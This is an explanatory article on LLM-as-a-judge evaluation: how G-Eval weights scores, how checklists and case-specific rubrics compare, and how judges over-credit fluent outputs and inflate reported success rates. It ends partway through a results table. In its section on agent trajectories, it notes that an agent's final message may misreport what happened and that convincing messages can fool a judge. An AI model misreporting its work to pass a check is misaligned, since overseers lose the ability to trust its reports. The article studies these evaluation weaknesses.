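# G-Eval and hand-written scoring rubrics for LLM judges: how they score, where they are biased, and when they over-credit fluent outputs

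## Scoring text with a language model and a written rubric

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, usually one written by another language model, or to evaluate an AI agent's work. Its prompt consists mainly of the material to grade and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with a scale. The judge returns a number, a label or a verdict, and in most set-ups a short explanation. The best-known method of this kind is G-Eval, introduced in 2023, in which a person writes the criteria and a general-purpose model grades the text without any extra training.

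A rubric can be very short. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, asked ChatGPT to score the fluency of news summaries from 0 to 100. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by machine.) Their prompt named the two ends of the scale and defined fluency as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. The article and summary followed, and ChatGPT replied with a score and a short comment.

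The main doubt about such judges concerns fluency in a broader sense, meaning how well-formed, readable and confident a text is, whether or not it is right. A judge that sees only the text may over-credit a polished but unsuccessful one, scoring it higher than it deserves.

### Why open-ended text is hard to grade

A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but it can't grade a news summary that way. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* that a good summary has to capture the key information, stay faithful to the article and read coherently, but there is no single correct way to do this. Quality also has several aspects, and a summary can read well while getting the facts wrong.

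Researchers have traditionally asked people to score text, which is slow. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, complained that human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, add that careless raters can make a comparison between systems worthless, and that it is hard to recruit the same raters again to repeat a study. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that used human raters on long texts, and found that only around half included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they rated. These problems matter for LLM judges too, since researchers mostly validate them against human ratings.

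Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU as a cheap substitute. It counts how many words and word sequences (up to four words long) in a machine translation also occur in one or more human translations of the same sentence. A repeated word earns credit no more times than it appears in the reference that uses it most. A translation consisting of "the" seven times therefore scores 2/7 for single words against "The cat is on the mat", instead of full marks. BLEU then combines the scores for the four sequence lengths and lowers the result if the translations are shorter than the references. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a similar family of measures for summaries, which count the overlap between a machine's summary and human-written ones.

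Both measures reward closeness to a particular wording, and a good text may use a different one. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that had to report that a hotel, the Donatello, had internet access, and produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". Human raters gave this 6 out of 6. The word-overlap measures, rescaled to the same range, averaged 1.4, because the human reference was "the donatello has internet". Across 2,460 outputs from three systems, none of the 21 metrics tested reached a moderate correlation with human ratings of individual sentences. The metrics were somewhat better at spotting bad sentences than at telling adequate ones from good ones.

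The BLEU paper acknowledged in a footnote that scores on single sentences would often differ from human judgment, but relied on the errors cancelling out over a large test set. For translation, they largely do. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. It concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU as a quick diagnostic for translation systems, but not on individual texts or on tasks other than translation.

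### The turn to prompted models

In the first half of 2023, several groups gave language models much the same instructions as human raters. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, prompted nine versions of GPT to grade translations. Their method, GEMBA, worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. With those models, it matched human labels better than any metric in the previous year's shared competition, at least when comparing whole translation systems. Chiang and Lee gave models the same instructions and questions as human raters and got results similar to those of experts.

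Wang and colleagues compare a language model with word overlap most directly. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings, and measured how closely each metric's ranking of the summaries matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Three versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap, averaged between 0.17 and 0.21. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT, now long out of date, averaged between 0.40 and 0.43 depending on the prompt. That was only slightly better than the best older metric in the comparison, a smaller neural model trained on news summaries, which reached 0.385. Wang and colleagues also warned that ChatGPT could lose its advantage on datasets whose human ratings depended heavily on a reference text, where simple overlap does very well.

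Convenience, as well as accuracy, probably helped the method spread. A prompted judge needs no training data, and a researcher can switch from grading coherence to grading politeness by rewriting a sentence. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracks the spread of LLM judges through 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period of the study, while BLEU and ROUGE remained in use. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked an LLM judge against human evaluation, which means much of the field relies on judges whose error rates nobody has measured on the task at hand.

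### Kinds of judging

In single-output scoring, the judge grades one text, say 4 out of 5 for coherence. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. With a yes/no criterion, it answers a question about one detail ("Does the summary name the winner?") or about the whole task ("Did the agent complete the booking?"). Gao and colleagues report that pairwise comparison worked better than scoring for the medium-sized models of 2023, and that the best format varied from one judge model to another. The better of two answers may still be wrong, so finding out whether an output succeeded requires judging it by itself.

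Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a known correct answer that the judge sees next to the text. How much it helps should depend on the task. For an arithmetic question, the reference gives the judge the answer it would otherwise have to work out. A reference summary is only one of many good summaries. When Wang and colleagues added one to their 0–100 prompt, ChatGPT's average agreement with people on SummEval fell from 0.425 to 0.402.

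Agents raise a further problem, because success depends on what actually happened and the agent's final message may misreport it. The judge therefore reads a trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions, tool results, messages and final answer. Some test environments also provide an environment reward, a programmatic check of whether the agent did the task. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, the program compares the final database with the correct one. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that this check is often missing where people need it most. In a live system, for example, testing whether an agent can issue a refund could mean issuing a real one.

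There are three ways to make an LLM judge. For a hand-written rubric judge, such as G-Eval, a person writes the criteria and gives them to a model that has not been trained further for grading. For a fine-tuned judge, developers train the model's weights further on examples of grading. For an induced rubric, they leave the weights unchanged and use a search procedure to rewrite the rubric until the verdicts fit a set of labelled cases, as Quinn and colleagues do.

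### Measuring whether a judge is right

Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, is the usual measure for graded scores. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). If people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8.

Spearman correlation depends on the order of the scores, not their level, so a high correlation is no evidence against over-crediting. If people give three summaries 1, 2 and 3 points out of 5, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge over-credited every summary by two points.

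For pass/fail verdicts, one example can illustrate all the measures. In this example, four of ten outputs succeeded and six failed. The judge passes three of the four successes and two of the six failures. A failed output that the judge passes, like these two, is called a false pass.

| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-pass rate | successes passed ÷ all successes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
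| False-pass rate | failures passed ÷ all failures | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the true-pass rate and (1 − false-pass rate) | (0.75 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40 |

Sensitivity is the statistical term for the true-pass rate, and specificity is the term for 1 minus the false-pass rate. Chance agreement, in the last row, is the accuracy expected if the judge assigned its passes at random. Here the judge passes half the outputs and 40% truly succeed, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Kappa is 0 when the judge's accuracy is no better than chance agreement and 1 when agreement is perfect.

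Accuracy, the most familiar of these measures, is misleading when agents mostly fail. Quinn and colleagues tested judges on 62 τ-bench runs, of which 10 succeeded and 52 failed. A rule that marks every run as a failure gets 52 of 62 right, an accuracy of 0.839, but its kappa is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5 because it never finds a success. The G-Eval-style judge, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to apply a hand-written rubric, had a lower accuracy of 0.726. It passed 2 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 52 failures, so its kappa was only 0.026 and it could barely tell successes from failures.

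Researchers disagree about which measure should replace accuracy. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against kappa because it shifts with the proportion of successes in the test set and can fall toward zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. They prefer balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified, 75.2% of the time, the judge that best ranked a group of models, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

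However, balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the false-pass and false-fail rates. Quinn and colleagues think this is wrong for agents, because a false pass lets a broken agent through, while failing a good run only means a retry. They put the false-pass rate first. Readers also need the true-pass rate, because a rule that fails everything has a perfect false-pass rate of 0.

### The success rate a judge reports

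Most people who use a judge never look at single verdicts. They look at the share of outputs that passed. That share mixes the judge's correct passes with its false ones:

observed rate = (true rate × true-pass rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-pass rate)

In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts 200 tasks and completes 40, a success rate of 20%. The judge has a true-pass rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.3, so it passes 36 of the 40 successes and 48 of the 160 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 84 out of 200, or 42%, more than double the true rate. Over half of the passes are false.

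The inflation is worst for weak systems, because they produce more failures that the judge can pass by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with these two error rates and show that it overstates the success rate of any system whose true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. If both error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978.

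A reported rate can also be nearly right only because the judge's errors cancel out. The Qwen2.5-7B judge above passed 11 of 62 runs, or 17.7%, against a true rate of 16.1%, but nine of those passes were false and it failed eight runs that had succeeded.

The judge's errors also distort comparisons between systems. Collot and colleagues show that a judge shrinks a true difference by a factor equal to its true-pass rate minus its false-pass rate, which is 0.6 in the invented case. If one agent completes 20% of the tasks and a better one completes 30%, the judge passes 42% and 48%, so a ten-point gain is measured as six. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. If the second agent also completes only 20% of the tasks, but its more convincing final messages raise the judge's false-pass rate from 0.3 to 0.4, the judge passes 50% of its attempts, compared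 with 42% for the first agent, even though both complete the same number of tasks.

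## How G-Eval turns a criterion into a score

G-Eval takes a criterion that a person wrote, such as a definition of coherence, and produces a decimal score. Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft described the steps in *G-Eval* (2023) and tested the method with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest. Developers still use the method, and they use the name "G-Eval" even more often.

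### From the criterion to a form with one blank

A person first writes a task description. For news summaries, this is a few lines explaining that the model will receive one summary of an article and must rate it on one metric. The person then adds the criterion and its scale. Coherence, for example, is rated from 1 to 5, and a coherent summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information" instead of just listing related facts.

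Next, the model writes instructions for itself. Liu and colleagues add the line "Evaluation Steps:" to the prompt and let the model continue. For coherence it produced three steps:

1. Read the article and identify the main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers those points in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues call this list an automatic chain of thought. The name is a little misleading, because a chain of thought is usually a model's reasoning about a particular case, whereas these steps are general instructions that the model writes before it has seen any summary. G-Eval then uses the same steps for every summary.

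The steps the model generates can differ from the instructions a person wrote. For coherence, the second step includes checking whether the summary covers the key points, which is closer to relevance, a separate criterion in the same benchmark. In the prompt for rating how engaging a chat reply is, the third step is to explain the rating, but the form at the end allows only a score.

The prompt ends with that form. It comes after the article and the summary, and consists of the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" followed by "Coherence:". The model then writes a number. Each criterion has its own prompt, so rating a summary on four qualities takes four prompts.

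### Weighting the possible scores

Liu and colleagues saw two problems with the simplest method, which is to use the number in the blank as the score. On some tasks one digit dominated, often the 3 on a five-point scale, so the scores hardly varied and correlated poorly with human ratings. The models also gave only whole numbers, even when explicitly prompted for decimals, which left many summaries tied.

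The cure relies on how language models produce text. Before a model writes its next token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write. At the blank in the form, it therefore has a probability for each possible score. G-Eval multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

In this invented example, the judge is most likely to give both summaries a 3:

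| Score | Probability for summary A | Probability for summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Most likely score** | 3 | 3 |
| **Weighted score** | 2.80 | 3.40 |

A and B tie without the weighting, but B scores higher with it because the judge's second most likely score is 4 for B and 2 for A.

The formula assumes that the five probabilities add up to 1, but in practice the model also gives some probability to tokens that are not scores. *AXIS* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in time series that borrows the method, describes correcting for this by dividing each score's probability by the total for all five. A program also has to read the probabilities at the token where the score appears. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which the score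 was the fourth token of the reply. At the first token, ChatGPT gave the word "Score" a probability of about 77% and the digit 3 less than 0.1%, so the probabilities there carried almost no information about the rating.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had it fill in the form 20 times at temperature 1, the setting at which a model draws each token with the probability it has computed. They used the share of each score among the 20 answers as its probability. For summary A, GPT-4 might answer 2 six times, 3 twelve times and 4 twice, which again gives 2.80. With GPT-4, the weighted score is therefore just the average of 20 ratings. For the two summaries in the table, this average would typically miss the exact value by about 0.14 points, so a gap of 0.6 is fairly reliable, but a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance.

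Weighting each possible score by its probability makes the final scores finer-grained, but it doesn't correct for a lenient judge. If a judge gives a bad summary a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, the weighted score is still 4.1.

### A coherence score for a false summary

Liu and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a football story. In the article, the pundit Paul Merson has restarted a row with Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder who came on as a substitute with only seven minutes left of a 0–0 draw with Burnley. In the summary, it is Merson who comes on. G-Eval gives this summary a weighted score of 2.59 for coherence. (The average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, so the 2.59 probably came from GPT-3.5's token probabilities and not from 20 GPT-4 samples.)

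Nothing in the example, including the low score, shows that the judge detected the mix-up. The criterion concerns structure, so a summary in which Merson comes on late, barely touches the ball and complains about it afterwards could be coherent and entirely false. The generated steps have the judge refer back to the article, so a factual error may well affect the score, but neither the criterion nor the steps specify how much an error should lower it.

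A judge has to score factual accuracy separately. SummEval does this with a criterion called consistency, which measures whether the article supports what the summary states. Averaging the criteria can still hide a low consistency score. A summary that scores 4 for coherence, 5 for fluency, 4 for relevance and 1 for consistency averages a respectable 3.5 even though it gets its facts wrong.

### Agreement with human ratings in 2023

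Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with human ratings on three benchmarks:

- SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The reported correlation is an average over articles, so it measures how well a judge ranks summaries of the same article.
- Topical-Chat has 360 replies in conversations. People rated them for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, meaning whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation.
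- QAGS tests whether summaries from two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, are factually consistent with their articles. Here the form contains a yes/no question instead of a five-point scale.

The strongest older competitor was UniEval (2022), a much smaller model trained for evaluation. It turns each quality into a question about the text. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings.

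| Benchmark | UniEval | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.575 | 0.440 | 0.582 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.446 | 0.386 | 0.507 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.449 | 0.424 | 0.506 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.426 | 0.385 | 0.547 |
| Topical-Chat: average | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.588 |
| QAGS: average | 0.575 | 0.461 | 0.611 |

Fluency here is SummEval's own criterion, which covers only the quality of individual sentences.

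G-Eval with GPT-4 beat UniEval in every row, though only narrowly on coherence. With GPT-3.5, it lost to UniEval on both summary benchmarks. GPTScore, another method from 2023, rates a text by how likely the model would have been to write it. With the same GPT-3.5 model, GPTScore averaged 0.417 over the four SummEval criteria, compared with 0.409 for G-Eval. G-Eval's lead on summaries therefore seems to come more from GPT-4 than from the form or the weighting.

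G-Eval's lead also depends on the type of correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. On Topical-Chat, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Pearson correlation of 0.575, barely above UniEval's 0.552. On the CNN/DailyMail half of QAGS, UniEval had the higher Pearson correlation, 0.682 to 0.631. Liu and colleagues warned that G-Eval with GPT-4 tended to favour summaries written by GPT-3.5 over those written by people.

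### What each part contributed

To find out which parts of G-Eval mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them and ran GPT-4 on SummEval again. The averages they printed have a problem, however. The abstract and the results table both give 0.514 as GPT-4's average correlation on SummEval, but the four correlations in the table average 0.536. The other GPT-4 rows don't add up either:

| Version of G-Eval (GPT-4, SummEval) | Printed average | Actual average of the four criteria |
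|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Without generated steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Bare request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The preprint explains part of this, because Liu and colleagues reported lower fluency correlations there, with 0.455 for the full method, 0.438 without weighting and 0.403 without steps. With those figures, the printed averages for the second and third rows are correct. Apparently, the fluency column changed before the paper came out at a conference in December 2023 and nobody updated the averages. The headline 0.514 doesn't match the preprint either, where the four correlations average 0.523. The bare request is new in the conference version, and its printed average is too high.

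With the corrected averages, weighting and generated steps each add about 0.016, close to the printed 0.012 and 0.014. But the bare request, which omits the task description, the criterion and the generated steps, now scores 0.071 below the full method, twice the printed gap. It also falls below UniEval's 0.474, while the printed figure puts it slightly above. Removing the generated steps alone lowers the average by only 0.016, so most of the difference must come from the hand-written task description and criterion.

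Gains of 0.016 are small enough to doubt. *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* reports that Microsoft later rewrote the prompts to suit more kinds of text and repeated the SummEval test. With the same new prompts, two variants of the June 2023 GPT-4, which differed in how much text they could take in, averaged 0.516 and 0.496. That difference of 0.020 is larger than the effect of removing the weighting or the steps in the original test.

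Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average from 0.346 to 0.409. But GPT-4's gain disappears on another measure, Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. GPT-4 scored about 0.46 on tau without weighting and 0.44 with it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, because a pair of summaries that the judge scores equally can't count as an error. That is plausible, but their evidence for weighting GPT-4's scores is still only a small gain on one of two measures.

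Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found further problems when they ran the released code on the GPT-4 answers published by Liu and colleagues. Their results were quite different from those in the paper. The problems were worst for fluency, where the published prompt used a different definition from SummEval's human raters and a scale of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5. The released fluency answers also came from a prompt without generated steps. Chiang and Lee's recalculated tau for fluency was 0.457, close to the 0.455 in the conference version and far from the preprint's 0.378. This suggests that the conference version's fluency results are closer to the released data, but it is uncertain whether they measure the full method.

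### Later tests of the generated steps

Chiang and Lee then tested the steps, using the June 2023 version of ChatGPT as the judge and averaging 20 ratings per text. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings over all 1,600 SummEval summaries.

| What ChatGPT had to produce | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with generated steps (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
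| Score only, no steps | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free answer, no steps | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation, no steps | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score, no steps | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The generated steps helped on three criteria and hurt on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On the 360 Topical-Chat replies, they made no significant difference on naturalness, coherence or engagingness, and hurt on groundedness. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

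The instructions about what ChatGPT should write mattered more than the generated steps. Letting it analyse the summary before scoring, without the steps, beat the G-Eval prompt on every criterion. Asking for the score first and the explanation afterwards worked about as well, even though the explanation came too late to influence the score. When ChatGPT was free to answer as it liked, it mostly replied with a bare number, as it did under the "scores only" instruction, yet the numbers usually agreed better with people. Chiang and Lee guess that when a model is going to explain a rating, it picks one that is easier to justify. Small differences in the form's wording changed the correlations with human ratings by more than 0.1 on some criteria, several times the effect of the steps on GPT-4.

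### Later tests of the weighting

Later evidence is more favourable to the probability weighting. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the probability-weighted mean for four judges: GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging. The judges scored pairs of answers, and people had preferred one answer in each pair. A judge earned a full point for favouring the same answer and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset.

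On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, a benchmark for predicting such preferences, the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. When the judges wrote no explanation, replacing the most likely score with the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties account for nearly all of GPT-4o's gain, as Liu and colleagues had suspected. Its most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the right answer 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. This adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. A finer scale did not resolve ties as the weighting did. When the judges scored from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of the pairs, presumably because it kept giving the same few scores.

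These experiments test only whether the better answer gets the higher score, so they don't provide evidence that weighting prevents over-crediting. In a variant that bears slightly on leniency, Wang, Zhang and Choi lowered each answer's mean score according to how much probability the judge gave to scores below the mean. An answer that the judge thought might deserve a 2 therefore lost more than one it confidently scored 6. Accuracy rose slightly, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

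Their results on explanations seem to contradict Chiang and Lee's. When a judge wrote a short explanation before the score, its probabilities were concentrated around one score. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the mean was used as the score, Llama's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

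The two studies used different judges and tasks, and they also read the score differently. Wang, Zhang and Choi had the judge write a single explanation and then looked at the score probabilities, by which point the explanation had largely settled the score. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 replies, each with its own explanation, and averaged the scores, so different lines of reasoning could lead to different scores. Explanations may therefore be harmless, or even useful, as long as the judge writes several, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test multiple explanations.

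Temperature could matter for a similar reason. In Chiang and Lee's tests, the G-Eval prompt's correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 at temperature 1 to 0.356 at temperature 0.3. A model at low temperature chooses its most likely token more often, so one digit would again dominate the scores, which averaging was meant to prevent.

Developers can read the probabilities directly from only some models. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, GPT-4o supplied probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens, but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 supplied none. For models like these, developers still have to estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly. Fewer than 20 samples can be enough, since Chiang and Lee found that results changed little beyond five.

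### What people now call G-Eval

G-Eval has become a general-purpose tool. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as a metric for which users specify their own criteria, such as coherence or factuality. Liu and colleagues tested it on a much narrower range of text, summaries and short chat replies, and cautioned that judging answers to free-form instructions might need more flexible criteria.

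The description of G-Eval has also changed since 2023. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model first generates a detailed rubric, with no mention of the criterion that a person writes, although the human-written text made the largest difference in the 2023 tests. The guide also adds a final step that divides the score by the maximum to put it between 0 and 1. On a 1-to-5 scale, the worst possible text then gets 0.2, which could confuse anyone who expects a total failure to score 0.

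Other versions change what the judge sees or writes. The "advanced G-Eval prompt" in *AXIS* keeps the probability weighting but adds an expected answer, which the judge compares with the actual answer in writing before giving a score. Quinn and colleagues used the label "G-Eval-style" for a judge of agent runs, a very different task from rating summaries. The weighting also appears without the G-Eval name. *RubricRefine* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools, applies it to a 20-letter scale from A to T, and had to exclude o3-mini from those tests because the model doesn't provide token probabilities.

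"G-Eval" now often means little more than a prompt with a rubric and a scale. In *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation*, for example, Qian and colleagues (2026) used it to rate Chinese chat replies for informativeness, coherence and humanness, on 200 dialogues from each of three datasets. Their prompt has a criterion, three generic steps and a blank for a score from 1 to 5, but they don't describe any probability weighting. The judge was GPT-3.5, though the table of its scores is headed "Human evaluation results". Qian and colleagues justify the method by citing G-Eval's close agreement with people. Liu and colleagues had measured that agreement on English texts, with other criteria, and got their best results on summaries with GPT-4.

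## Forms of rubric and whether judges follow them

In G-Eval, the judge gives one number per criterion and has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Two other common forms of rubric leave the judge less to decide. A checklist breaks the criterion into yes/no questions, and a case-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one request must contain.

### One reply under three rubrics

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares a scale and a checklist on a single chat reply. In a conversation about concerts, one person mentions that the Foo Fighters once played so loudly that New Zealand's seismic monitors picked it up. The other replies, "I know, I think I have heard that before", and adds that it was really cool. Human raters gave this reply 3 out of 3 for naturalness.

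With the G-Eval prompt, the judge (apparently Mistral-Large, a 2024 model) gave the reply 2 out of 5. With the checklist, it answered yes to seven of eight questions, such as whether the message was clear and whether the tone was consistent. It answered no only to "Does each sentence directly relate to the topic being discussed?", which seems harsh, since the whole reply is about the concert.

In an invented example, a case-specific rubric for the same reply gives 3 points for responding to the story about the loud concert, 5 for adding a fact or asking a question, and 2 for not contradicting anything said earlier. The reply meets the first and third criteria.

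| Rubric | Judge's answers | Calculation | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale | 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 | (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) | 0.25 |
| Checklist, share of yeses | 7 yes, 1 no | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| Checklist, every check must pass | 7 yes, 1 no | one no means failure | 0 |
| Case-specific, weighted points | 2 yes, 1 no | (3 + 2)/10 | 0.50 |
| Case-specific, every check must pass | 2 yes, 1 no | one no means failure | 0 |

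The scores differ partly because the rubrics cover different things and partly because they combine answers differently. All eight checklist questions concern how the reply reads, so a reply that adds almost nothing to the conversation can score 0.88. If the score is simply the share of yes answers, several trivial successes can outweigh one serious failure. Weights reduce this problem, but someone has to choose them. Requiring every check to pass removes it, and makes sense when each requirement is essential. For example, an agent that books the right flight for the right passenger on the wrong day should not get two thirds of the credit.

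The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. An output that meets all ten then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the judge fails about 40% of perfect outputs. An output that misses exactly one criterion passes only if the judge gets that one wrong and the other nine right, with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.03. The share of yeses differs little between the two outputs, averaging 0.95 for the perfect one and 0.86 for the one that misses a criterion. In practice, a judge that misreads an output will probably get several criteria wrong together, so the true figures would be less extreme.

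### What a checklist changes

CheckEval is only partly a hand-written rubric. A person divides a quality such as fluency into parts (formatting, grammar, completeness and readability) and writes a few questions for each. GPT-4o then adds questions, some from new angles and some more detailed. For example, it derives a question about the spelling of names from "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" Finally, a model removes duplicates, questions that stray from the definition, and questions where a "yes" would not mean better text. Lee and colleagues had people choose the parts because models working alone often departed from the benchmark's definitions.

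The checklist was tested against the G-Eval prompt with 12 judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, on SummEval summaries and Topical-Chat replies. Its scores correlated better with human ratings, by 0.10 on average, but the gain varied widely. Switching to the checklist raised GPT-4o's correlation on SummEval from 0.32 to 0.50 and Mistral-Large's only from 0.52 to 0.55, and it lowered Mistral-Small's on Topical-Chat from 0.58 to 0.47. The comparison put G-Eval at a disadvantage because each judge gave only one answer per text, without the original method's probability weighting or averaging.

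The checklist made a larger difference to how well the judges agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, though not whether the judges are right, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On SummEval, it rose from 0.05 to 0.67 for three large open models, but only from 0.06 to 0.24 for three small ones. A checklist plausibly helps because two models can easily differ over where a 3 becomes a 4, but have less room to differ over whether a sentence is complete.

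Checklists were worse than G-Eval's scale at distinguishing bad chat replies from very bad ones. When a reply was poor, the judges answered no to nearly every checklist question about groundedness, so bad and very bad replies got similar scores. This matters for ranking weak systems, but hardly at all for deciding whether an output passed.

### Criteria written for one case

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a patient who takes ACE inhibitors but still has a blood pressure of 145/95. The criterion requires the answer to name a standard second-line drug class and a correct initial dose.

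This is far more specific than "rate the accuracy from 1 to 5", but the judge still has to identify the correct dose. A criterion that stated the drug and dose would turn the task into a comparison, much as a reference answer does, but it might fail an answer that recommended an equally good alternative. The example also combines two requirements, so a judge can wrongly give credit for the drug alone.

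ResearchRubrics (2026) applies the same idea to long reports by research agents. Its criteria, also written by people, cover the user's explicit and implied requests, how well the report combines its sources, and its references, among other things.

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how to grade written legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the particular task improves an LLM judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. However, the studies behind this conclusion used different human references and rarely reported how well the human graders agreed with each other. Nagl also found no test of how automatic graders treat a defensible solution that differs from the expected one, or a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake. German examination law protects students in both situations, but a rubric built around one expected solution could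 easily penalise them.

### How well judges verify single criteria

Checklists and case-specific rubrics both depend on the judge answering each question correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases. Each case has an output, one criterion and a human label that states whether the output meets it. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens, and in the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging about 49,000.

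The table gives balanced accuracy, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four types of criterion. Peng and colleagues published the results in June 2026.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
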